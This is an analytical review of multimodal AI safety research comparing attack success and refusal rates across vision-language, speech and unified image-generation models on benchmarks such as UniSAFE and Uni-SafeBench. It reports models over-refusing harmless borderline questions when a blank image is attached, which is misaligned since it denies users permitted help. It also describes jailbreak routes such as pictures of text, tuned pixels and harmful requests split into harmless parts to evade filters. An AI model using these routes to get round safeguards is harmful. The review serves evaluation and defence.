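Zou and colleagues' results also suggest that the kind of image matters more than whether there is one. On MM-SafetyBench, which presents harmful requests in several formats, the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5 7B was 49.2% with text, 45.4% with a generated picture of the subject and 69.3% with a picture of the harmful words. Compared with text, pictures of the words raised the success rate in all five models tested, by 19 to 25 percentage points, while generated pictures lowered it slightly in three. This fits Derner and Batistič's results with pictures of text.

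### When an image makes a model refuse

If images inherently made models less likely to refuse, even a blank image should do so in every model. To test this, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent typed requests with and without a blank white image. Some requests were harmful, and others were borderline, meaning harmless questions on sensitive subjects such as privacy or violence. Each cell of the table gives the figure for text alone, then the figure for the same text with the blank image.

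| Model | Borderline requests refused | ASR for harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% / 63% | 18% / 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% / 46% | 6% / 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% / 34% | 11% / 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% / 13% | 14% / 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38% / 37% | 4% / 7% |
| InternVL3 8B | 48% / 55% | 5% / 2% |
| Pixtral 12B | 4% / 2% | 48% / 81% |

The blank image made three of the four commercial models much more likely to refuse harmless borderline questions. It also made them less likely to comply with harmful requests, though the change for GPT-4o mini was small enough to be due to chance. In Pixtral 12B, it instead raised the ASR by 33 points. Zhang and colleagues found a 39-point rise in LLaVA-1.5 7B. Wei and colleagues had already reported a 28-point rise in the same model on a different set of requests.

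Filters around the commercial models can't fully explain the extra refusals. Zhang and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-VL 8B locally, without filters, and the blank image still raised its refusals of borderline questions by about 30 points in each of three runs. In the two previous generations of the same family, refusals rose by only 8 points and 1 point. Something in the newest generation's training apparently made it more cautious when an image is attached.

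This pattern could explain why GPT-4o gave many more generic refusals when Appen's prompts included an image. It fits Pixtral 12B less well, since Appen's attacks on that model succeeded slightly less often with images, though those images were not blank.

Caution about attached images could be reasonable if people attach them to risky requests more often than to harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues could not check whether people do, but they showed that the models' caution also depends on details unrelated to risk. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate on the borderline questions was 22 percentage points higher with a black image than with a white one. Telling the three affected commercial models to ignore the image reduced the increase in refusals by only 6 to 12 points.

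D'Incà and colleagues calculated a refusal direction from text alone in three newer open models, Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B, and compared it with the internal states that images produced. The states for both safe and unsafe images leaned towards refusal, most clearly in Gemma. In the older models that Zou and colleagues studied, images pushed the states away from refusal.

D'Incà and colleagues then estimated what all images have in common by averaging the states produced by plain images in random colours, and subtracted that average. After this correction, unsafe images leaned towards refusal and safe ones away from it. In these models, an image therefore seems to add a shift that is unrelated to its content and masks a safety signal shared by text and images. The shift favours refusal in some models and compliance in others, so it probably depends on training rather than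 on anything inherent in images.

Even within one model, protection can depend on the task. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-VL 8B, harmful questions about a picture produced internal states near those associated with refusal, while matching requests to locate something in the picture produced states closer to those associated with compliance. Safety training moved both sets of states towards refusal.

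### Whether pixels give attackers more freedom

Another explanation is that attackers can tune images more finely than text. Text is made of discrete units, so an attacker can replace one word with another but can't make a word 1% different. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 brightness values, and an optimisation program can adjust all of them at once by tiny amounts. Gulati and Raval mention this freedom as a reason why VLMs are more vulnerable than text-only models, as do Zou and colleagues.

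A related argument is that safety training teaches the language model to respond to the limited set of points that represent words, whereas an image can be represented by any point between them. Zou and colleagues cite a supporting experiment in which converting continuous image representations into discrete ones significantly reduced unsafe answers.

The advantage is greatest when the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the answer. Developers of commercial models keep the weights private, so an attacker has to send the model many queries or, as Jain and colleagues describe, develop the attack on another model and hope it transfers. An image tuned closely to one model's encoder and connecting layer may have no effect on another's. Jain and colleagues argue that encoders inherit weaknesses from the image models they are built from, which could help an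 attack transfer between products that share an encoder. But success in tuning an image easily against one open model is, by itself, weak evidence that the image will work on a commercial system.

The argument also leaves much of the other evidence unexplained. Nobody tuned the blank images that raised Pixtral's ASR, or Derner and Batistič's pictures of text. Llama 2 Chat lost many of its refusals even for text-only requests.

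### Whether text-only safety training is enough

If a VLM inherits its refusals from the language model, developers might be able to repair them by training on text alone. An earlier study found that this worked better than safety training on image-text pairs and took about a sixth of the computation. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) suspected in *VLSBench* that this result was due to the benchmarks. In many of them, the typed question reveals the harmful content of the picture, a problem they call visual safety information leakage. For example, one picture of gambling comes with text asking how to set up an online gambling site, so a model can refuse the request without using the picture.

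Their formal definition uses a judge J, which labels a pair of text T and image I safe or unsafe. An unsafe pair leaks if the judge also labels the text unsafe without the image (J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe). Using a version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as the judge, they found that almost every pair labelled unsafe in four existing benchmarks leaked. In FigStep, which presents harmful requests as pictures of text, the judge labelled 54.8% of the pairs unsafe, and it labelled 54.4% unsafe from the text alone.

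This check can't distinguish a leaky benchmark from a judge that makes little use of the pictures. In HarmBench-mm, a benchmark of harmful multimodal requests, the judge labelled only 31% of the pairs as unsafe, so it may have missed many cases where the harm was in the picture.

The training experiments are more convincing. Hu and colleagues built VLSBench, a set of about 2,400 image-text pairs in which the typed question looks harmless and only the picture reveals the danger. They then compared models trained on text-only safety examples with models trained on VLGuard, a set of image-text safety examples. On FigStep, text-only training raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's share of safe answers from about 51% to 96%, close to the 99% that VLGuard achieved. On VLSBench, where GPT-4o counted refusals and suitable warnings as safe, the gap was wider:

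| Model | Safe answers before | After text-only training | After image-text training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 8.7% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that text-only training is enough when the text reveals the harm, but that image-text training works better when it doesn't. Text-only training can still carry over surprisingly well. In Qwen2-VL, it achieved more than four fifths of the improvement that image-text training did, compared with half in the smaller LLaVA model and less than a third in the larger one. Models that connect pictures with words better may also be better at applying what they learn from text, though the experiment did not test this.

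The low scores on VLSBench also warrant some caution, because one of its published examples of an unsafe answer suggests a pretend-prison game for children in a picture, which many people would consider harmless.

Lee and colleagues found much weaker transfer. They used text-only examples to train a VLM based on Tulu 2, another language model, to prefer safe answers. Its attack success rate fell from 64.7% to 40.9% on text but only from 95.4% to 90.8% on images. Training on image-text examples instead reduced the rates to 19.5% on text and 14.0% on images. The text-only training had limited success even on text, so poor transfer only partly explains its failure on images.

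Safety training on images can also fail to transfer to text. When Lee and colleagues mixed VLGuard's image-text safety examples into Llama 2 Chat's visual training, the attack success rate on images fell from 96.2% to 3.1%, but on text it fell only from 54.4% to 44.8%. Adding the safety examples after the visual training brought both below 1%. The model then refused 73.2% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, even more than the original Llama 2 Chat had.

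More recent tests also suggest that image-text training may not be a complete solution. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tried three such methods on a benchmark of everyday dangers and found limited gains. Only one method helped every model, but it improved Qwen2.5-VL's score by about 1% and made models refuse more safe requests.

D'Incà and colleagues use text data to strengthen a model's refusals without retraining it. Their method takes the refusal direction from text, removes the shift that all images share, and then amplifies whatever tendency to refuse remains. They report a 59.4% gain in refusals on a test of video jailbreaks with Qwen3-VL. The method requires access to the model's internal states, so customers who use a commercial model through an API can't apply it themselves.

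Making models more cautious can also stop them from using what an image clearly shows. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked three VLMs harmless questions about pictures, once normally and once with an instruction not to answer if they were uncertain or the image didn't explicitly show the answer. With that instruction, Qwen3-VL 8B went from answering everything in one set of 2,000 questions to declining about a third. (The paper's table gives the figure as 0.32 under a percentage heading, but 0.32% would be only six questions.)

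Gupta and Chakraborty argue that the models still had the visual information when they declined. They corrupted each image and measured how much the model's score for the first word of its response changed. The score changed even when the model declined, but that first word was the start of a refusal, so the result shows that the image influenced the refusal, not that the model still represented the answer. Their stronger evidence is that suppressing the refusal direction recovered answers supported by the image. The study varied an instruction rather than safety training, so it shows that caution can override visual information, but not how often safety training causes this.

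### Speech

Developers teach language models to hear much as they teach them to see. They first train an audio encoder and a connecting layer, usually with the language model fixed, and then train everything together. An omni-model is a single network that handles text, images and sound. Developers train it to represent a spoken sentence internally in nearly the same way as the typed version.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Curse* that the more closely a model's internal states for speech match those for text, the more likely weaknesses in text are to carry over to speech. They compare the model's internal states for typed requests with those for the same requests spoken aloud. They measure the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If the divergence is no more than δ, the probability of a harmful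 answer can differ between speech and text by at most √(δ/2).

If δ is 0.02, the two probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points, but at δ = 2 the limit reaches 100 points and no longer rules anything out. Chen and colleagues' estimates of δ ranged from 0.02 to 3.33 for Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, depending on the kind of jailbreak, and were all above 3 for another model, InteractiveOmni.

The researchers also gave five omni-models 100 undisguised harmful requests, both typed and spoken. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the answers was 0.04 for typed requests and 0.05 for spoken ones. The share of answers without a recognisable refusal phrase rose from 10% to 26% when the requests were spoken. The models therefore refused less explicitly in response to speech, but their answers were hardly more harmful. Jailbreaks written for text often worked in speech too, though on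 average they produced less harmful answers than when typed.

The same mathematics applies to refusals. If a model represented speech and text identically, its safety training would be as hard to circumvent with spoken requests as with typed ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that defences may also carry over, and found that the divergence between speech and text could be small for plain requests that the models handled safely in both forms. Matching the two more closely should therefore make a model's safety on spoken requests more like its safety on typed ones, whether that is better or worse.

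Something similar may explain why Derner and Batistič's pictures of text succeeded much more often in Slovenian than in English. The models' representations of pictured and typed text may be less alike in Slovenian than in English, but testing this would require measuring the models' internal states.

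## Text answers against generated images: the UniSAFE benchmark

Testing a model that generates both text and images can show directly whether harmful content gets through more often as an image than as text. UniSAFE, released in March 2026, tries this on 15 models. Harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 30.4% of the time when they asked for images and 8.1% when they asked for text. For Google's Gemini 2.5, the figures were 48.3% and 33.0%. However, the image and text requests were not matched, and human raters saw a smaller gap than the automated judges did. These problems might account for all of Gemini's gap, but GPT-5's is too large for that.

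### Seven tasks

Four of UniSAFE's seven tasks produce an image. The model generates an image from a typed description, edits one image, combines two, or generates an image and then edits it over three more turns. The other three tasks produce text. The model answers a typed request, the same request shown as an image of text, or a question about an image that supplies part of the harmful content.

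UniSAFE starts from descriptions of target harmful outputs. It turns each of 781 harmful images into four requests, one per image task, and each of 1,226 harmful texts into three, for a total of 6,802 items. (An appendix table lists 862 image targets, which would make 7,126.) Gemini 2.5 Pro generated much of the material. Two experts reviewed each scenario, and a third settled disagreements. Because the four image requests in a set target the same picture, differences in their success rates should mostly reflect the task.

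Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL 72B judge every output. Each model decides whether the output breaks the rules and rates its risk as 1 (no harm), 2 (moderate risk) or 3 (high risk). A refusal automatically scores 0. The published attack success rates (ASRs) are averages over the three judges, with equal weight for each category of harm.

### Results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
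|---|---|---|
| Image from a typed description | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Edit of one image | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Combination of two images | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Image edited over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| **Average for image output** | **30.4%** | **48.3%** |
| Text from a typed request | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| Text from a picture of the request | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| Text from a picture and a question | 12.7% | 36.0% |
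| **Average for text output** | **8.1%** | **33.0%** |

(The paper's appendix gives GPT-5's average for image output as 32.97%. The results for the four tasks don't produce that figure, but Gemini's three text results do, so it is probably a copying error.)

GPT-5's ASR was almost four times as high for images as for text, while Gemini's was about one and a half times as high. When only typed requests for an image are compared with typed requests for text, GPT-5's gap stays at 20 percentage points, but Gemini's shrinks from 15 points to less than 8. About half of Gemini's gap therefore comes from the other tasks.

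UniSAFE also includes pictures of the harmful requests from its typed text task, printed on a white background. In the table, these pictures succeeded slightly less often than the typed versions with GPT-5 and 10 points less often with Gemini. This agrees with Derner and Batistič, who found no average advantage for pictures of text in English.

### Filters stop images, while the model itself declines text

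UniSAFE also recorded how each product refused. It counted a refusal as model-level when the first 20 characters of the answer contained a phrase such as "I cannot". For image requests, both products refused only at the system level, with an error or no output. For text requests, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model and most of Gemini's from the system.

This could explain much of the difference between the two products. The model's frequent refusals protect GPT-5's text answers but apparently not its images. Gemini relies mainly on filters for both, and its attack success rates for images and text are closer. Two products are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are what one would expect if trained refusals prevent more harm than filters do.

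However, the absence of model-level refusals doesn't show that the model would have drawn whatever the filters let through, because a model can't refuse a request that a prompt filter has already blocked. UniSAFE also used the developers' APIs, which may handle image requests differently from the consumer apps. Its result therefore applies to image requests sent through an API. In ChatGPT, the chat model may also refuse requests.

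A separate experiment suggests why a model that learned to refuse requests in text might still generate prohibited images. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) trained Janus-Pro, an open unified model, to refuse requests for pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for prohibited content. The model then refused 89% of ordinary requests for such pictures, but only 24% of requests using a rare phrase for feet that the researchers had taught it beforehand.

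That result mainly shows that the refusals depended on wording, which can also happen in a text-only model. A second result is more relevant to images. After the refusal training, Janus-Pro could still draw feet in its standard image mode, which starts drawing immediately and gives the model no opportunity to decline in words. The training had changed how the model replied to requests but had not removed its ability to draw feet.

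Aerni and colleagues found a similar separation between words and images in a commercial product. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. The descriptions failed 45% of the requirements on the researchers' checklists, compared with about 6% for the drawings. The product could draw details that it couldn't reliably describe, so a safeguard that depends on the model describing what it is about to draw could miss them. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5's architecture is unknown and that it may call a separate image model, though they think the two would probably share a representation of images and text.

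UniSAFE suggests that models sometimes recognise harmful content and produce it anyway. The researchers asked each model whether its own outputs were unsafe and compared its answers with the judges' verdicts. The leading models agreed with the judges only about 60% of the time. This is weak evidence of recognition, because if the judges rated 40% of a model's outputs unsafe, the model could reach 60% agreement by calling every output safe.

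### Harmless parts that make a harmful whole

Editing, combining and multi-turn requests succeeded more often than direct requests for the same images in five of six comparisons. The exception was Gemini's ASR for combining two images, which was half a point lower than for direct requests.

The likely reason is that a direct request describes the harmful picture in full, so a prompt filter can recognise it. The other three tasks split the harmful idea across parts that look acceptable by themselves, so filters that check the typed instruction and the uploaded picture separately find nothing wrong with either. To block the request before anything is drawn, a system has to work out what the parts will produce together. Otherwise, only the output filter can catch the result.

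If this explanation is right, the products should refuse combined requests less often than direct ones. UniSAFE's published scores make it possible to check. Let R be the share of requests refused and H the share of outputs rated high-risk. If the ASR counts refused requests as failed attacks, the scoring rules imply that:

average risk = (1 − R) + ASR + H

H must lie between zero and the ASR, which limits the possible values of R. For example, with Qwen as the judge, GPT-5's direct image requests had an average risk of 0.72 and an ASR of 23.4%. R must then be at least 1 − 0.72 + 0.234, or about 51%.

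By the same calculation for all three judges, GPT-5 refused between 51% and 71% of direct image requests and between 17% and 33% of requests to combine two images. Gemini refused between 20% and 50% of direct requests and no more than 15% of requests to combine images. Both products blocked requests to combine images less often, as the explanation predicts.

The effect on harmful output was smaller. GPT-5's refusals fell by at least 18 points when the request combined two images, but its ASR rose by only 8. Many of the additional pictures it generated must have been acceptable, perhaps because an indirect request leaves the model more room to draw something harmless.

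The way the researchers made the input pictures may have exaggerated Gemini's weakness by raising its ASR for editing and combining images. They made the pictures with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which they later tested on the image tasks, and discarded items when it refused to draw an input. The remaining pictures had therefore passed Gemini's own safeguards. This doesn't explain why GPT-5 had the same weakness.

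Models can also produce harmful text when a request combines harmless parts. When a picture supplied part of the harmful content and a typed question supplied the rest, GPT-5's ASR was 12.7%, about twice its ASR for text-only requests. Gemini's ASR was nearly the same for both kinds of request.

UniSAFE can't show whether the systems overlook the picture, the instruction or the connection between them, because both the picture and the wording change from task to task. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) describes a more controlled test for image editors. It pairs 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, with the same nine instructions, for a total of 5,940 requests. An editor that checks only the wording would refuse requests with safe and unsafe pictures equally often, so if it refuses more of those with unsafe pictures, the difference must come from the pictures.

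### How comparable the image and text results are

UniSAFE's design supports comparisons among the four image tasks and among the three text tasks. It is much less suited to comparing images with text, because it doesn't test the same harmful target as both an image output and a text output.

The categories of harm also differ, with seven for the image tasks and nine for the text tasks. Six category names appear in both sets. Only the image tasks cover copyright and the use of people's likenesses, and only the text tasks cover cybersecurity, privacy and scams. Each category has equal weight, so the choice of categories affects the averages, especially for text, where success rates varied much more between categories than they did for images.

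Even categories with the same name can set different standards for text and images. The violence rules for images prohibit showing someone brandishing a weapon. The closest text rule prohibits making or passing on threats, so a thriller could describe an armed confrontation without breaking it. One published image target is a film make-up artist finishing a fake wound on an actor, which counts as graphic violence in the benchmark. Some images that count as successful attacks are probably ones many people would expect an image generator to draw. Threats and assaults without gore were among the categories where image requests succeeded most often.

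Gemini's results are also harder to interpret because Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced the pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the text. The difference in results could reflect how Google trained each model rather than anything about images and text.

Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these problems in a July 2026 pilot, reported in *TY=>0*. They gave one Google model 400 harmful requests and changed only the requested form of the output. Compliance was 43.8 percentage points higher for images, but they did not measure whether the output was harmful.

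### Human raters saw a smaller gap

UniSAFE checked its automated judges against three human raters, who scored up to 3,540 outputs from GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen. The judges' average risk ratings had a correlation of 0.962 with the human ones, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. UniSAFE presents this as strong support for its method.

This figure is based on 20 averages, one for each combination of model and task, not on individual outputs. A correlation also doesn't show whether ratings are consistently too high or too low. If the judges rated every text answer half a point too low, they could still rank the models correctly but would make text look safer than images.

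The published averages suggest that something like this happened. The table shows mean risk ratings for the outputs that people checked. The Qwen results come from two models, Qwen-Image for pictures and Qwen2.5-VL for text.

| System | Judges, images | Judges, text | People, images | People, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.27 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
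| Qwen | 1.97 | 1.67 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

People and the judges gave images nearly the same ratings, but people rated text about 0.3 points higher on average than the judges did. Under the human ratings, the gap between images and text shrinks by more than a third for GPT-5 and by about 70% for Gemini, and it disappears for Qwen. For direct typed requests, people rated Gemini's text as riskier than its images (1.69 versus 1.42).

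A difference in scoring may explain part of this. Human raters were instructed to give refusals a 1, but UniSAFE's scale gives them a 0. If some written refusals reached the raters and kept the 1, the human averages for text would be too high. This is unlikely to explain the Qwen result, since the researchers report that none of the open models refused requests.

The three judges also disagreed about text. Gemini 2.5 Pro found violations in 2.1% of GPT-5's answers to typed requests, while GPT-5 nano found them in 12.3%. The paper says that GPT-5's ASR for text was below 5%, which is roughly true if Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only judge, but not if the three judges' results are averaged. For Gemini's answers to typed requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure was 22.6% and GPT-5 nano's was 52.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was judging its own answers, but it was also more lenient than GPT-5 nano towards GPT-5 and Qwen,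 so this doesn't show that it favoured itself.

With every judge, GPT-5's average attack success rate (ASR) was higher for images than for text, ranging from about twice as high with GPT-5 nano as judge to more than nine times as high with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Gemini was the model tested, the comparison between typed requests for text and typed requests for images depended on the judge. With GPT-5 nano as judge, the requests for text succeeded slightly more often.

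### Open models with the opposite result

For three open models, the average ASR was higher for text than for images:

| Task | Nexus-GEN | OmniGen2 | UniWorld-V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image from a typed description | 42.6% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| Edit of one image | 40.2% | 44.9% | 45.5% |
| Combination of two images | 28.1% | 26.1% | 28.5% |
| Image edited over several turns | 19.4% | 17.3% | 36.0% |
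| **Average for image output** | **32.6%** | **36.0%** | **42.4%** |
| Text from a typed request | 43.1% | 44.3% | 49.8% |
| **Average for text output** | **42.5%** | **37.3%** | **46.8%** |

These are also the only open models with results for all seven tasks. Their low rates for combined and multi-turn requests pull down their image averages. For direct typed requests alone, images have a higher ASR than text answers for OmniGen2 and UniWorld-V1, and the two rates are almost equal for Nexus-GEN. Of the 13 systems with results for both kinds of direct request, only Nexus-GEN didn't have a higher rate for images.

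UniSAFE suggests that open models may do well on the harder tasks because they often don't understand the instructions and draw something harmless instead. Commercial models can follow such requests, so their safeguards have more harmful output to block. The open models' outputs for these tasks also included fewer high-risk images, which fits this explanation.

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, which compared two diffusion models with five unified ones, all with their external safeguards switched off. The diffusion models produced fewer unsafe images, often because they did not understand the prompt. On 50 complicated unsafe prompts, 80.0% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were garbled or just displayed the words of the prompt. Across all the models, the safety classifier marked 99.4% of such images as safe.

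To check whether the unsafe words had caused the damage, Leng and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large still produced damaged images 75.5% of the time, so the cause was difficulty with the sentences rather than avoidance of the subject. The five unified models each produced damaged images at most 5.5% of the time on either set of prompts. The study didn't include Nexus-GEN, OmniGen2 or UniWorld-V1, but it shows that a benchmark can easily count a model's inability to handle a prompt as safety.

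Weak editing doesn't fully explain the differences in ASR, however. Of the two open models for which the UniSAFE paper gives editing scores, UniWorld-V1 scored slightly higher than Bagel (3.26 against 3.20) but had a much lower ASR for multi-turn editing (36.0% against 60.2%). The editing score may be a poor measure of how well a model keeps track of four turns.

The paper's broader claim that more capable models are less safe is also weakly supported for images. It reports a correlation of 0.53 between drawing ability and image ASR across four models. Recalculating the correlation from the scores in the same table gives about −0.28, and the reported figure seems to use only the results for direct requests. Four models are too few to support a conclusion in either direction. A better test would calculate ASR only for outputs that resembled the requested image at all.

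Weak ability can also make a model's text answers look safe. Show-o, a small open model, had one of the largest gaps in the benchmark, with an ASR of 60.6% for images and 6.9% for text. Almost none of the requests sent as pictures of text succeeded, possibly because the model couldn't read them. Its successor, Show-o2, uses a different language model, Qwen2.5. For typed requests, Show-o's ASR was 60.6% for images and 15.5% for text, while Show-o2's was 65.8% for images and 54.1% for text. The gap narrowed from 45 points to 12 because the text answers became more harmful, while the images became no safer.

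## Open models that can refuse in words but not in pictures: Uni-SafeBench

Uni-SafeBench, a benchmark released in April 2026, tested eight open unified models on harmful requests for text and pictures. All eight sometimes refused to write harmful text, but none refused to draw a harmful picture. Between 58% and 76% of their pictures were still safe, seemingly in large part because the models failed to draw what the user asked for.

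### Two ways to judge an output

Uni-SafeBench contains 2,939 malicious requests in seven tasks. Two tasks produce images, with 390 requests to generate a picture from a description and 229 to edit an existing one. In the other five, the model answers in text to 630 text-only requests and 1,690 questions about a picture. The researchers took most of the requests from older test sets, so the picture requests do not match the text requests.

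Uni-SafeBench tested 16 models: two text-only models, three vision-language models, nine open unified models and two commercial systems. The open model Chameleon and the commercial system GPT-4o had no image generation available for testing, so Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is the only commercial system with image results.

A judge model, Qwen3-VL 8B, assessed each output in two ways. For contextual safety, it received the request, a summary of the user's intent and the output. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a man outside a jeweller's and ask for a version in which he is stealing a necklace. The result could pass for a film still by itself, but it is contextually unsafe because, judged together with the request, it is a false accusation.

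The judge scored intrinsic safety from the output alone, so written instructions for making malware fail the test no matter who asked for them. The test's list of unsafe subjects includes politics and religion as well as gore and hate, so the judge could mark down a harmless picture of an election rally.

An output counts as safe overall only if it passes both tests, and a refusal passes the contextual one. The percentages of safe results below use this combined standard.

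### No refusals for pictures

| Model | Text requests refused | Safe text results | Picture requests refused | Safe picture results | Drawing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JanusFlow | 1.4% | 16.2% | 0.0% | 76.2% | 0.318 |
| Harmon | 42.7% | 79.7% | 0.0% | 72.3% | 0.346 |
| Emu3 | 2.1% | 17.3% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 0.346 |
| Tar-1.5B | 50.3% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 68.7% | 0.364 |
| Janus-Pro | 39.8% | 63.5% | 0.0% | 66.2% | 0.358 |
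| Show-o2 | 51.9% | 89.4% | 0.0% | 65.9% | 0.392 |
| Bagel | 16.2% | 51.4% | 0.0% | 63.6% | 0.375 |
| Tar-7B | 30.8% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 0.388 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 67.6% | 99.0% | 22.3% | 66.9% | 0.370 |

(The text columns cover typed requests only. The drawing score comes from a separate benchmark of harmless but complicated descriptions.)

The zeros partly reflect how the researchers counted refusals. The judge could label an image only "safe" or "unsafe", so even a harmless image could not count as a refusal. The zeros therefore mean that the open models always returned a picture, though their training may still have influenced what it showed.

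The software that runs a model can also prevent it from refusing in words. In the standard image mode of Janus-Pro, one of the eight models, the software begins the reply with a marker that opens an image. When Aerni and colleagues let their refusal-trained version answer in words first, it usually declined ordinary requests for the prohibited pictures. A unified model can therefore refuse a picture request if the developer trains it to and lets it produce text first.

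Otherwise, the refusal has to come from software around the model. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* shows this with the open image editor Qwen-Image-Edit. When run locally, the model carried out all 5,940 of the benchmark's edits, harmful or not. Alibaba's hosted version blocked 6.8% of them, each time returning an error message without an explanation.

### Weaker refusals in text

Several of the unified models also lost much of the text safety of the language models they were built on. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only chatbot, gave safe results for 98.1% of the typed requests. Three unified models built on it gave safe results for 89.4% (Show-o2), 66.0% (Tar-7B) and 51.4% (Bagel). Tar-1.5B scored 87.6% and Harmon 79.7%, compared with 96.5% for the smaller Qwen model they both use. The losses resemble those that Lee and colleagues measured when Llama 2 Chat was adapted to take images.

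The researchers call this "unification-induced safety degradation", but they do not claim that combining the two abilities alone causes it. Turning a chatbot into a unified model also changes its architecture, training data and objectives, and developers generally do no further safety training. The difference between Show-o2 and Bagel suggests that these choices matter a great deal.

Uni-SafeBench misleadingly contrasts Janus-Pro's 63.5% with the 97.8% of DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat, a vision-language model from the same company. The paper lists Janus-Pro as built on a base model, one without a chatbot's safety training. The base version of DeepSeek-VL, which can't generate images, scored 64.8%, almost the same as Janus-Pro. In this family, the gap seems to come from safety training rather than image generation.

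The results for Show-o2 also conflict with those of *UniSAFE*, where more than half of the typed requests to the same model family succeeded. *UniSAFE* suggests that the language model, Qwen2.5, partly explains this, because Qwen models had the highest risk scores in its tests. In Uni-SafeBench, Qwen2.5 was among the safest models in text. The choice of requests may explain some of the conflict. Uni-SafeBench's typed requests extend AdvBench, an older set of blunt harmful instructions, and safety training probably handles blunt requests best.

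### The first word of the answer

To look for a mechanism, the researchers examined how three models began their answers to the 630 typed requests. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. The researchers took three measurements at the first token:

- Entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each token. It is zero when the model is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.
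- Refusal mass, the total probability of tokens that typically open a refusal.
- Refusal margin, which compares the scores of those tokens with the scores of the alternatives. A positive margin means that refusal is ahead.

| Model | Entropy | Probability of the likeliest token | Refusal mass | Refusal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.097 | 0.971 | 0.942 | +7.5 |
| Tar-7B | 0.537 | 0.857 | 0.173 | −6.4 |
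| Bagel | 2.880 | 0.287 | 0.00002 | −11.9 |

The probability of opening with a refusal was close to 1 for Qwen and close to 0 for Bagel. These requests contain no pictures, so difficulty interpreting images can't explain the difference.

The researchers suggest that unification puts precise safety responses in tension with varied output, which would flatten the token probabilities. This explanation fits Bagel better than Tar-7B. Tar-7B was still fairly confident about its first token, but that token usually didn't begin a refusal, so a model can evidently refuse less often without becoming much less certain.

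The first token also only partly predicts what a model does next. Bagel refused 16.2% of these requests with a refusal mass of almost zero, so its refusals must usually have opened in other ways. Qwen's refusal mass, by contrast, was 94%, but the judge counted only 27.3% of its answers as refusals, perhaps because it classed many polite refusals as ordinary safe answers. The refusal rates for text are therefore rough, and Tar-7B's slightly higher rate than Qwen's does not mean it was more cautious.

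The experiment also cannot isolate the cause. That would require training copies of Qwen for equally long on text alone, on image understanding alone, and on image understanding and generation together. If only the last copy lost its refusals, learning to generate images would be the likely cause. Lee and colleagues' results make that outcome doubtful, because their model lost many refusals without learning to generate images.

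### How much safety is failure to draw

Four of the eight open models were safer with pictures than with text, which suggests that refusals were not the main source of safety. JanusFlow and Emu3, the two least safe models in text, were among the three safest with pictures.

Bagel shows the same pattern when the text requests are questions about pictures. It gave safe results for 63.6% of picture requests but 38.6% of harmful questions about harmless pictures. The mix of subjects explains little of this gap, since the averages over the 13 subjects that both tasks cover are 63.6% and 42.5%. The gap was largest for personal identification documents, with 90.0% for pictures and 31.6% for text, and almost as large for illegal activities, with 63.3% and 6.7%. For self-harm, pictures were less safe than text, with 20.0% compared with 57.1%.

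None of these safe pictures can be the result of a refusal in words. The drawing scores suggest that a good part of the safety comes from models being unable to draw what was requested. Across the eight open models, the published figures give a correlation of −0.88 between drawing ability and safety, so models that drew better tended to produce less safe pictures. The relationship is strong, although eight models are few and some of them are closely related. Some requests may also have been too mild to produce a harmful picture, and some developers may have kept harmful images out of the training data.

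Gemini refused 22.3% of the picture requests, but its share of safe results was about the same as the open models' average. If all of its refusals counted as safe, only about 57% of the requests it accepted led to safe results, a lower share than for any open model.

The pattern is even clearer for editing, although only three models could do it:

| Model | Editing score | Malicious edits refused | Safe results | Safe results among edits not refused |
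|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tar-7B | 33.5 | 0.0% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Bagel | 69.4 | 0.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.5 | 35.8% | 52.4% | about 26% |

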